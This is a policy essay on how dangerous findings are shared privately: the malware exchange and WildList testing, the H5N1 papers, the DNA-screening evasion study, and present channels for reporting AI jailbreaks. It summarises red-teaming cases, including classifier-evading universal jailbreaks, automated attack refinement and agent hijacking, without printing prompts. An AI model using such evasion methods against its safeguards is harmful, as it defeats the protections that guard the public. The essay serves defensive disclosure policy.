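Anti-virus firms depend on one another for malware samples because no single firm sees all the malware in circulation. *The WildList is dead, long live the WildList!* (Marx and Dessmann, 2007) describes a network of trusted parties that usually exchanged samples once a month. Each member shared all the non-confidential samples it had received that month within a week of the month's end. Some firms had already moved to weekly or daily exchanges.

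Testers also needed samples, and they needed to agree on which ones mattered. The WildList began in 1993 to cut through marketing claims, according to *The wild WildList* (Landesman, 2007). Volunteers, mostly at anti-virus firms, reported the viruses they saw, and a virus counted as "in the wild" if at least two of them reported it. The list of names was public, but the samples, a collection called the WildCore, went only to some vendors and testers. To earn the VB100 certificate from Virus Bulletin, a magazine that tests anti-virus products, a product had to detect every virus on the list and raise no false alarms.

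Vendors received the samples before the test, which weakened it. Marx and Dessmann, who worked at the testing laboratory AV-Test, found that the list usually came out about 40 days after the month it covered. Many testers then used a version that was three months old, to give vendors time to add detection, so samples could be five months old by the time of the test. A product could pass without having recognised any of them when they were new, which was when its users needed protection.

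The list was also small and narrow. It gained about 13 samples a month on average, while AV-Test was receiving around 225,000 new malware files a month by 2007. Only programs that copied themselves could appear on it. Marx and Dessmann cite Panda Software figures in which Trojan horses, which don't copy themselves, made up 83% of new malware in the first half of 2007 and worms only 8%. The raw counts exaggerate the gap, because many files are slight variants of one program, but leaving out whole categories of malware was still a real shortcoming.

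In May 2007 the list named 84 reporters, of whom only 11 had anything to report. Only 10% to 15% of those named appeared independent of the anti-virus industry. Marx and Dessmann speculate that vendors might report only the samples their own products could detect. They also note that the list's owner sold certifications and so had a financial reason to keep the test easy. Bontchev, himself a reporter for the list, had criticised its slowness and reporting methods in *The WildList* in 1999, and Marx and Dessmann found many of his points still unanswered eight years later.

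*The “undead” WildList*, a blunter post by the rival testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, reports that most of the vendors' technical staff at a 2007 workshop in Reykjavik admitted that the industry loved the list because the tests were easy to pass and good for marketing. AV-Comparatives sold a different kind of test, so it had an interest in making this claim. The post also explains that products sometimes failed these easy tests because of false alarms or very old viruses still on the list, or because their vendors hadn't received the WildCore. Unequal access would also be a problem for any private attack set, because the tested developers' scores aren't comparable if only some of them have seen the attacks.

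Landesman defended the list as more relevant than ever. Hawes (2008), in *A commitment to quality and reliability*, replied for Virus Bulletin that critics had misunderstood the VB100, which regularly checked vendors' competence and reliability and was not meant to cover all malware. That is a fair defence of a minimum standard, and the standard did catch failures. Seltzer (2008), in *The Anti-Malware Certification Problem*, recalls the derision when Microsoft's OneCare failed a WildList test. But a minimum standard can't show which of two passing products is better, and buyers who saw a 100% score had little reason to think it was only a minimum.

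Marx and Dessmann proposed keeping the samples but removing the vendors' head start by testing each product with archived updates from the end of the reporting month, before its vendor could have received the list. AI evaluators could do something similar if developers kept old versions of their models and safeguards available for testing. The industry mostly took other approaches. By 2010, according to *Call of the WildList*, some vendors had withdrawn from tests that relied heavily on the list, and most mainstream testers had supplemented or replaced those tests with dynamic ones, in which testers run the malware and observe how the product responds. In August 2011, according to the security firm Cyren, an extended list dropped the rule that samples had to copy themselves.

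### AMTSO's rules for testers

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose guidelines date back to 2008, addresses several of these faults. AMTSO's *Sample Selection for Testing* (2016) recommends that testers collect fresh, varied samples of malware that is common in the real world, and that they do so independently of vendors. Testers who use vendors' collections should draw on them in a balanced way so that no product gets an advantage. AMTSO also warns against padding a test with near-duplicates and doubts that a few dozen samples can support statistical conclusions.

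These aims conflict. Samples from commercial sources are fresh and somebody has already checked that they work, but they may be less varied and less independent. Samples that a tester collects alone need much more checking. Where freshness matters most, AMTSO allows the tester to run every sample first, check afterwards which ones worked, and count only those.

AMTSO also warns testers that scanning a sample with several anti-virus products doesn't prove that the sample works, and that it favours the products whose verdicts the tester relied on. Online scanning services can also leak the test set to vendors before the test. The AI equivalent would be trying a secret jailbreak on a developer's public chatbot, where the developer may log the prompt and learn from it before the test begins.

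Testers and vendors will still disagree about individual samples. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) sets expectations for how both sides behave during a test. AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* shows how a dispute stage works in practice. Nine of the 21 vendors in that test gave feedback. They disputed 38 samples, and the laboratory accepted 25 of the objections, mostly for files that behaved suspiciously but were not clearly malicious. This did not change the rankings. AV-Comparatives rejects vendors' claims that a plainly malicious file is clean.

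An AI developer would want the same chance to dispute a result if it thought a judge had scored a harmless answer as a successful attack. But a vendor needs to know which sample it is disputing, so allowing disputes reveals part of the test, and the tester then needs new material for the next round.

### The arrangements compared

| | MAPP | linux-distros | CERT/CC | Malware exchange and WildList |
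|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Have protections ready when the patch comes out | Let distributors prepare fixes together | Get flaws fixed and inform the public | Improve detection and test it on real malware |
| Admission | NDA, a suitable security product, no attack tools | Record of quick fixes, a voucher, public discussion | CERT/CC's trust and an ability to help | Trust between firms; named volunteers as WildList reporters |
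| Material | Flaw details, occasionally demonstration code | Flaw details, sometimes exploits | Flaw details | Working malware |
| Time limit | 6 hours to 5 days before the patch | 14 days | 45 days, with exceptions | No end date |
| Sanction | Suspension or expulsion | No set penalty, but a duty to investigate and report leaks | No set penalty for leaks; slow vendors face publication without a patch | Little in practice: almost no listed reporter ever lost their place |

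### What carries over to AI

MAPP exists because customers take time to install patches. A developer that hosts its own model doesn't have that problem, since one change to its safeguards protects every user at once. Outsiders also can't read the fix the way one read the Linux repair in jefftk's story, although they can still probe the model to see what has stopped working. By contrast, the developer of an open-weight model can't patch the copies people have already downloaded.

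The embargoes carry over less well to jailbreaks, because they depend on a fix making publication reasonably safe. A software flaw is usually a specific mistake in the code. Patches are sometimes incomplete, which is why linux-distros members test them, but once the mistake is gone, a reworded exploit won't work either. A jailbreak exploits behaviour the model has learned, and a fix often blocks the reported version but misses its variants, as the bakery's filter did. If a finder publishes the prompts on day 14 or day 45, misusers may be able to adapt them into versions that still work.

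The two-stage release on linux-distros offers a better model than waiting until the developer has blocked every variant, which may never happen. An embargo without an end also removes the pressure that CERT/CC's deadline puts on vendors. With a two-stage release, a finder can set a date for publishing the explanation and decide separately about releasing the working prompts, depending on how well the fix holds up against variants.

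In this respect jailbreaks are more like malware than like software flaws. Marx and Dessmann point out that malware writers can produce a new variant by changing a few bytes or repackaging a file. Anti-virus firms responded by exchanging samples continually, without aiming for a final patch, and evaluators who need to keep testing new models need a similar exchange. Its recipients would also be more like those in the malware exchange than those in MAPP. Microsoft's ban on companies that make attack tools suits a programme for defenders, but a similar ban in AI would exclude many of the best evaluators, whose work is building attacks.

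The malware precedent has two weaknesses of its own. First, most of the samples that anti-virus firms exchange are already in criminals' hands, so a leak gives criminals little new. But a jailbreak that a specialist team spent months developing may exist nowhere else, so a leak could give misusers their first access to it. Second, AV-Test could replace an old sample with one of the thousands that arrived every day, while AI evaluators have to make many of their strongest attacks themselves. Following AMTSO's advice to use fresh material would therefore take them far more work.

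## How biology tried to restrict dangerous results to trusted readers

Dangerous results in biology sometimes exist in only one or two laboratories, unlike most malware samples. In 2011 a US advisory board proposed publishing two influenza papers without their methods and sending the methods only to people who needed them. Nobody found a way to restrict the methods to those people, and both papers came out in full. In 2025 the journal *Science* published a paper on AI-designed proteins. A non-profit holds the paper's riskiest data and code and releases them to approved applicants.

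### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird influenza virus that rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. It did not spread easily from person to person. That year two teams produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans in influenza studies. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent its paper to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams.

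The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to read the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board advised the authors to publish their general conclusions but leave out the methods and any other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The NIH said the government was working on a way to give those details to people with a legitimate need for them. The advice was not binding, but the journals held the papers back while they considered it. *Science* made its cooperation depend on a written, transparent plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

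The plan never came, partly because so many people had good reason to see the details. Public health laboratories wanted to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses, and many were in countries where H5N1 was circulating, including Indonesia and Vietnam, where the two teams' viruses had come from. A list of recipients long enough to be useful for surveillance would have been hard to keep secure, and a short one would have excluded the people nearest to the next outbreak. Fouchier had also described his work at a conference in Malta in September, so some of the details had already been disclosed.

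Registering readers would have been easier than vetting them. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, mention that GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus sequences, asks users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. GISAID had been running since 2008. But an institutional address is weak evidence of good intentions, and nobody had agreed on who should judge applicants for access to something as sensitive as the H5N1 methods.

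### The legal obstacles

The Freedom of Information Act made a government-run scheme especially difficult, because anyone can request records that a US federal agency holds. An agency that kept the missing methods would have needed a legal exemption each time it refused a request from someone outside the trusted group.

Classifying the methods would have provided an exemption, but then only people with security clearances could have read them, which would have excluded most of the foreign laboratories the scheme was meant to serve. A 1985 presidential directive also left little room for restrictions short of classification. It called for federally funded basic research to stay unrestricted as far as possible, and for the government to use classification where national security requires control.

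Export controls were the other difficulty. US rules largely exempt research that its authors intend to publish. Details that they deliberately withhold can lose this exemption, so sending them to a scientist abroad may require a licence. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending even his revised manuscript to *Science*. He objected but applied, and received the licence in late April 2012.

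### How both papers came out in full

In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together a small group, mostly influenza experts, in Geneva. They concluded that publishing the complete papers after a delay would do more for public health than publishing partial ones quickly. They thought a system for restricted access might be needed one day, but that its national and international complications could not be settled in time for these two papers.

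The NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The board said the revised papers did not seem to give information that would immediately enable misuse, that knowing the mutations could help surveillance, and that international cooperation on influenza depended on sharing results. Fouchier had also made clearer that his virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this outcome.

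*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. It is hard to say whether the new evidence or the lack of an alternative did more to change the board's mind. In December the board had recommended restricted access, assuming that somebody would build a system to provide it. By March its only practical choices were full publication or none, and several members who would have preferred restricted access may have voted for publication for that reason.

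### A weakness in DNA screening

The second case resembles a jailbreak more closely because it began with a weakness in a safeguard. Companies that make custom DNA screen their customers' orders to avoid supplying genes for toxins or dangerous viruses. Their software checks mainly for similarity to known sequences. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer there, asked whether freely available AI tools could rewrite a toxin so that it no longer resembled the original but might still work.

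They generated thousands of variants of one well-known toxin on a computer, and two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the variants through their screening software. Microsoft's feature on the work, *The Paraphrase Project*, reports that the variants passed undetected. A page of the same name on Horvitz's own site dates the internal report on this first study to 27 October 2023.

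A larger study followed, with authors from Microsoft, DNA suppliers, makers of screening software and others. In a Microsoft Research podcast, four of them describe how it worked:

1. The team chose 72 proteins of concern, made up of 62 toxins under export control or similar restrictions and 10 viral proteins.
2. For each one it generated between a few hundred and a couple of thousand variants.
3. It predicted the structures of about 70,000 variants and scored each on how realistic the prediction was and how closely the structure matched the original. Variants that did well on both were the likeliest to keep the original's function.
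4. It ran the variants through the screening tools, first as they stood and then with patches.

Before the patches, results varied a good deal between tools. Wittmann recalls that in some cases a tool flagged barely any of the variants most likely to work. With the patches, the tools caught about 97% of those variants on average. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science*, describe the detection rates as greatly improved. Nobody made the proteins to test whether they were toxic, so the 97% is a share of the variants that a computer judged likely to work. The patched tools might catch a higher or lower share of real toxins.

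### Whom the team told, and when

The team borrowed its procedure from software security. It told a few trusted people, including biosecurity staff at the White House, worked with the screening companies on patches, and kept quiet until the patches were widely in use. It told the industry's consortium of more than 40 members around July 2024. The team published a preprint in December 2024 and the *Science* paper in October 2025.

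Jacob Beal, whose employer RTX BBN makes screening software, pressed the others on whom they could safely tell. The group decided to include anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours, since such a person was already close enough to the problem. This rule is sensible because telling these people adds little risk. For the same reason, secrecy could give little protection here. The AI tools were open to everyone, so a capable outsider who thought of the idea could have rebuilt the work. Restricting the team's data and code mainly denied a shortcut to people with less skill.

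According to Wittmann, the major screening platforms had patched the original weakness within a week or two, but the team then spent one and a half to nearly two years deciding what to publish in the paper and how to release the rest. Governments, biosecurity organisations and other experts gave contradictory advice. Some said that defenders could build nothing without the details, while others said that nobody should ever share them. The team submitted a manuscript that left out sensitive material and explained why, but the peer reviewers asked for some of that material.

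### How access through IBBIS works

The solution was to deposit the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that works on safeguards for biotechnology. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead and a co-author of the paper, says the researchers asked whether publishing each item would make misuse any easier than it already was. They published everything that would not, so the *Science* version contains a good deal that the preprint had left out.

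The authors sorted the rest into three tiers:

- The first holds the rewritten protein sequences, which would save a misuser the work of setting up the AI tools.
- The second adds the record of which sequences the screening software flagged, and so also of which it missed.
- The third holds the code that generates and tests new sequences.

An attack set for AI models can be divided in much the same way, into prompts, a record of which prompts worked, and attack code, so a sender could set different terms for sharing each part.

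Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz's account of the scheme, describes how researchers get access. A researcher applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. If the committee approves it, the applicant must sign a usage agreement suited to the material, including non-disclosure terms, before receiving anything. The rules also provide for declassifying material once the risk has fallen, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can no longer run the scheme.

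Alexanian says the checks are modelled on those that DNA suppliers already apply to their customers, and focus on what should rule an applicant out. Most people with a real reason to see the data should get it. Applicants without a recognised institution can explain why they don't have one. IBBIS gives anyone it turns down a list of reasons, which they can dispute. This design is more generous than MAPP's, though the biosecurity committee still has to judge whether an applicant's explanation is good enough.

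Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment intended to pay for storage and the handling of requests in perpetuity. The arrangement is modeled on a Stanford study of AI that is endowed to last as long as the university. The announcement doesn't give the size of Microsoft's endowment.

A year after the scheme opened, no figures for applications, approvals or refusals appear to be public, so outsiders still can't tell how strict the committee is in practice or how long applicants wait. Microsoft says the arrangement allows other researchers to replicate and extend the work. A published replication by an independent researcher who got the material through IBBIS would be much better evidence of that than the existence of a procedure.

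### What had changed since 2012

| | H5N1 papers | AI-designed proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Custodian | None; the US government was expected to find one | IBBIS, a private non-profit |
| Division of the material | Methods either in the paper or out of it | Three restricted tiers, with everything else in the paper |
| Application procedure | None | Identity, affiliation and purpose, reviewed by a committee that gives reasons for refusals |
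| Journal's position | *Science* wanted a plan before it would leave details out | *Science* accepted the plan and published |
| Funding | None arranged | Endowment from Microsoft |
| Defence before publication | No specific fix | Patched screening software |

Microsoft said this was the first time, to its knowledge, that a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for handling dangerous information. Without the journal's consent, the authors might have had to choose between satisfying the reviewers and protecting the data. In both cases *Science* wanted to know how other scientists would get what the paper left out. The 2025 authors, unlike the earlier ones, could name the organisation that would answer requests.

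Using a private custodian also avoided one of the legal problems. The Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies, so nobody can use it to demand files from IBBIS. Export controls can still apply, since a contract between a non-profit and a researcher doesn't override them. Many of the toxins in the study were on control lists, so a custodian may need licences to send some of the material across borders.

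The second case was easier for reasons unrelated to IBBIS. The laboratories monitoring H5N1 needed the missing details themselves, and quickly. The DNA suppliers needed only the patch, which they had more than a year before the paper appeared, so the restricted files mainly served researchers who wanted to check or extend the study. Someone who finds a jailbreak in a hosted model can be in the same position as the researchers in the second case once the developer has fixed it. With an open-weight model, the finder is closer to the influenza researchers, who had no fix to wait for.

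IBBIS gives applicants the files themselves, so secrecy then depends on how those applicants behave. To keep more control over riskier biological AI tools, Carter and Butchello recommend that developers host the tool and let users send it requests through an interface. The developer can then monitor use, keep built-in protections in place, and be less strict about whom it admits. An evaluator could use attack code the same way, without holding a copy. This suits code better than data, since a list of sequences or prompts is exposed as soon as somebody reads it.

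A custodian has to keep updating the material it holds. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a co-author of the study, pointed out in October 2025 that its AI tools were already two years old, and said he would like the test repeated about every six months. Each repeat would produce new sequences and new failures that someone would have to sort into tiers. Few groups that find such results could endow a custodian for this work, as Microsoft did, so most would need an existing one that accepts material from others. Alexanian says that IBBIS is discussing a similar process with other holders of hazardous data from biological AI.

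## Channels for sharing AI attacks privately today

Someone who finds a dangerous jailbreak has no equivalent of IBBIS to give it to. The existing channels are bounty programmes, an agreement among large developers, testing by government institutes, and informal arrangements between individuals. Most send the attack to the developer whose model it breaks. This is useful for getting the flaw fixed, but much less useful to evaluators who want to test other models with the attack.

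### Bounties that require an NDA

A bounty programme pays outsiders to find and report flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic each run one for universal jailbreaks that get a model to answer dangerous questions about biology. Applicants fill in a form, and everyone the company admits signs a non-disclosure agreement.

Under the terms of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated 16 March, participants attack Constitutional Classifiers, the system Anthropic uses to detect and block jailbreaks. They get free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest protected model and a set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, using an internal rubric to set the amount according to how detailed and accurate the answers are.

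Under the NDA, participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without Anthropic's express consent, they may not disclose the questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models, the names of other participants, or "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)". The ban has no end date. The clause as written makes no exception for jailbreaks that are already public, although collecting reports of those is one of the programme's stated aims. Anthropic may indefinitely use, store, share or publish whatever participants submit. Once a participant has submitted an attack, only Anthropic can decide whether another developer or an evaluator gets it.

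OpenAI's programme started as a series of short campaigns. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten biological and chemical questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, offered the same sum for a jailbreak that covered five biological questions. The jailbreak had to work from a clean chat without setting off moderation. Both campaigns had the same secrecy clause: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA."

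On 9 July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, for GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Accepted applicants still sign an NDA, though the July announcement doesn't include its text. Neither company's programme page lists how many jailbreaks the company has received or paid for, so outsiders can't tell how productive the bounties are.

Some secrecy is easy to justify, because the question sets are sensitive and an unpatched jailbreak for biological weapons is dangerous in the wrong hands. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but argue that a ban on disclosure that outlasts the fix protects the company's reputation more than the public. They add that many universal jailbreaks work on several companies' models, and that the NDAs don't clearly let a finder warn the other companies. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone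 would sign an NDA just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. One user of the forum Hacker News, who described the GPT-5.5 bounty as well within their interests, wrote that an NDA in this area "is a lot to ask". A few complaints can't show how many skilled testers stay away, but few people have these skills, so losing many of them would hurt a company that needs them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an NDA that, like a two-stage release, treats the explanation of an attack differently from the working prompts. It would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let the finder describe the work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. The finder could always report the attack to governments and other affected developers.

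### Anthropic's cyber programme

Anthropic has already accepted looser terms for one kind of jailbreak. When it brought Fable 5 back into service in the summer of 2026, it opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks that unlock the model's hacking abilities. The programme runs on HackerOne, a platform that handles flaw reports for companies. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA. Finders can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they are explicitly free to report the same jailbreak to other affected vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe no similar permission to give it to an independent evaluator before publication.

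Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that outside pressure, rather than the severity of the risk, explains the difference from the biology programme. Fable 5 had only just returned to service, and Anthropic badly needed to show that it could handle such reports, which probably explains the timing. But participants in the biology bounty also receive a confidential question set, while the cyber programme, as announced, only takes in reports. The need to keep the questions secret would justify an NDA covering them, but it doesn't explain why a participant can't discuss a jailbreak that Anthropic has fixed.

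### Reporting outside these programmes

Someone who finds a jailbreak that fits neither kind of programme has poor options. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its general safety bounty. Anthropic excludes them from its public security bounty but provides an email address for reporting them and asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. Its list of voluntary commitments gives users another address for the same purpose. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem when they write that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to disclose a jailbreak for weapons of mass destruction directly to developers, although an email doesn't guarantee a reply, a deadline or a fix.

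Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) explicitly exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. Google relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe content and a form for reporting unlawful content. Both let users report a particular response but not describe the method behind it, so Google could block that response without learning how the user got it.

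SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to a safety email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is a single case, but if a report that serious gets no human reply, the address hardly works as a reporting channel.

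Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence, because a written record that a company knew of a danger could help plaintiffs prove negligence. They note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill that would limit developers' liability for mass harm. OpenAI withdrew its support after public criticism. The episode shows that developers worry about liability, but it doesn't show that this worry leads them to ignore jailbreak reports.

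### Sharing between developers

In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, signed an agreement to exchange security information. The Forum had already arranged briefings for researchers at other member firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on misuse. The new agreement covers unpublished material as well. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

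- Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended working. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means tampering with the data a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate models. Members can share who may be behind them, how they work and the technical traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or advanced hacking.

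*FMF Information Sharing*, the Frontier Model Forum's current overview, keeps the same categories. Attack tools belong in the vulnerability category. Sharing is voluntary, so a member that learns of a jailbreak affecting its competitors has no duty under the agreement to tell them. The agreement mainly serves to make sharing legally safe, since coordination between competitors can raise antitrust concerns and each member has trade secrets to protect.

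In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared vulnerabilities, safety protocols and "jailbreak repositories". A repository sounds more like a set of attacks than a single bug report, so some members probably now hold collections of attacks that others assembled. The Forum says this has helped firms improve their safeguards, but doesn't say how many jailbreaks they exchanged, which firms contributed, or what anyone fixed as a result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the channel. Annual totals would tell misusers almost nothing, and would show whether members use the agreement more than occasionally.

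Companies can also use the Forum to share attacks that the finders aren't allowed to share themselves. For example, a participant in Anthropic's biology bounty isn't allowed to tell OpenAI about a jailbreak. Anthropic's terms allow the company to share it but don't require it to, and the Forum gives it a way to do so.

The agreement does not include independent evaluators. The Forum's founding mandate was to build channels between companies, governments and civil society, but in March 2025 it restricted the exchange to its members. It next plans to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. It has also used the shared material to develop evaluation datasets and guidance on requests in biology and cybersecurity whose purpose could be harmless or harmful. It hopes to produce resources for the wider safety field that are too sensitive to release publicly, and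 evaluators might eventually be able to use these in their tests.

The Frontier Model Forum keeps this exchange separate from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority that something has gone wrong. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum's slides for a May workshop at NIST, warns against designing exchanges that accidentally trigger reporting duties. The advice is sensible if the aim is to get companies to share, because their lawyers would object if sending a jailbreak to a competitor set off a legal reporting deadline. The drawback is that several developers could know about a serious weakness while regulators do not.

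### Government institutes

Two government institutes test models under voluntary agreements with developers: Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and, in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The developer gives the institute access to its systems, and the institute reports the attacks it finds. Because the institutes work with more than one company, they are the closest government equivalent to the trusted evaluators required for private sharing.

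Most of what is known about this work comes from the developers. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI published *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* and Anthropic published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave the institute in-depth access, including tools and safeguard details that aren't public, and refers readers to the companies for the rest.

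| | OpenAI with CAISI | OpenAI with AISI | Anthropic with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they tested | Security of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user | Biological safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
| Access | Early access, then the released product | Safeguard prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, internal policies, the monitor's reasoning | Safeguard prototypes, models with no protection up to full protection, design documents, live classifier scores |
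| Findings | Two software flaws | More than a dozen detailed reports | Several kinds of attack, with no total |
| Time to fix | One business day | No times given | No times given |
| Changes | Both flaws fixed | Fixes to the product and to policy enforcement, further classifier training | Patches and a redesign of the safeguards |

CAISI at first thought the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents and got past those protections in about half of its attempts. A successful attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites they had logged into. The one-day fix was impressively fast, but it was for software flaws, so it is little evidence of how fast a developer can deal with a jailbreak.

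AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards took much longer, starting in May 2025 and continuing past the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI tried again, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI also used AISI's universal jailbreaks as a test set to measure improvements to its monitoring, and fixed settings that had let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering moderation.

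OpenAI let AISI see the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. An ordinary misuser has neither advantage, so the number of successful attacks overstates what one could achieve. OpenAI reports that, in AISI's view, the safeguards became substantially stronger, and that by the end developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. Outside the test, those warnings would probably have led to a ban. AISI didn't repeat this assessment of the safeguards in its own short statement.

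Anthropic gives no counts, but it describes one finding that led it to rebuild its safeguards. Government testers built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic's rebuild addressed the underlying weakness instead of patching that one attack, and this kind of fix also stops variants. The testers also wrote software that refines attacks automatically, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

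Neither company's account covers whether an institute may use such software, or anything else it develops against one developer's model, to test another developer's model. If the agreements forbid this, the institutes have to start over with each company, keeping only the skills their staff have gained.

This access may grow. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to future models that significantly advance capabilities, according to Quartz (2026).

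### The US clearinghouse for software flaws

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury and other agencies 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". AI models have become good at finding flaws in ordinary software, and the clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for those flaws, confirm that they are real, and help distribute patches. The order doesn't mention jailbreaks.

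The government launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July, about two weeks late. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House declined to name the participating companies. An official said the aim was to stop companies from wasting effort scanning for and fixing the same flaws. By 18 August, the experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

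Some attacks on AI systems rely partly on conventional software flaws, as CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent did, and a clearinghouse of this kind could still handle those flaws. It has no evident role for attacks that consist only of words.

A separate provision of the same order may do more for government evaluators. It calls for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, with confidentiality and non-disclosure terms. However, the testing described in the order is a classified assessment of how well a model can hack, not how well its safeguards hold. Gold noted in July that the government had not yet published the framework.

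### Release on request

Researchers can also share attacks without any institution, by offering withheld material to people who ask for it. *ADVERSA*, the work of one researcher without funding, offers its successful prompts on request. It reserves some summaries for "verified" AI safety researchers but doesn't explain how verification would work. MLCommons controls access to its benchmark's attacks more formally.

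Withholding the prompts probably makes little difference in this case. The study used a language model specially trained to write attacks, and the paper lists that model among the tools it releases. In 15 conversations with three leading models, it produced four jailbreaks, three of them on its first attempt. Someone with the hardware to run it could generate new prompts without asking the author for the old ones. The author argues that the tool's main use is defensive and that publishing exact templates would help misusers without benefiting research much. But his policy withholds the prompts while releasing the more powerful tool, the model that writes them. The stakes were fairly low here, since the successful requests were for things like a phishing email and a fake academic abstract, but the same policy would be a serious mistake with a more dangerous attack.

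With release on request, an author can share material with any evaluator they trust, without a developer's approval. But access depends on that one person, who may judge strangers badly, change jobs or stop answering email. The process also leaves no public record of who asked for the material and who received it, unless the author keeps one.

### Brokers

0DIN is an intermediary that pays researchers for jailbreaks. Its *Public Disclosures* lists jailbreaks released under its research terms and disclosure policy. Each entry describes the technique in a few lines and gives a severity rating, but omits the prompt. Many use familiar disguises, such as presenting a forbidden request as part of a story. The entries cover attacks on multiple models, so a developer can learn that a method works on more than one company's products.

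An evaluator could use these summaries to decide what to test for, but not to rerun the original attack. The list also doesn't show who received the full prompts before the summary came out, so readers can't tell from it whether any independent evaluator has tested with those prompts.

### A proposed clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a third party to replace the separate arrangements with one place to report. A jailbreak would pass through it as follows:

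1. A finder submits the jailbreak at any time of year, after an identity check and under an NDA with the exceptions they propose.
2. The organisation grades its severity against a common rubric, with outside specialists checking whether the model's answers are really dangerous.
3. It notifies every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. It can also host shared datasets that developers use to train their classifiers.
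4. When the embargo ends, it helps the finder publish with credit and pays a bounty funded by the participating developers. It also publishes totals for each model, including how many jailbreaks it received, how severe they were and how long fixes took.

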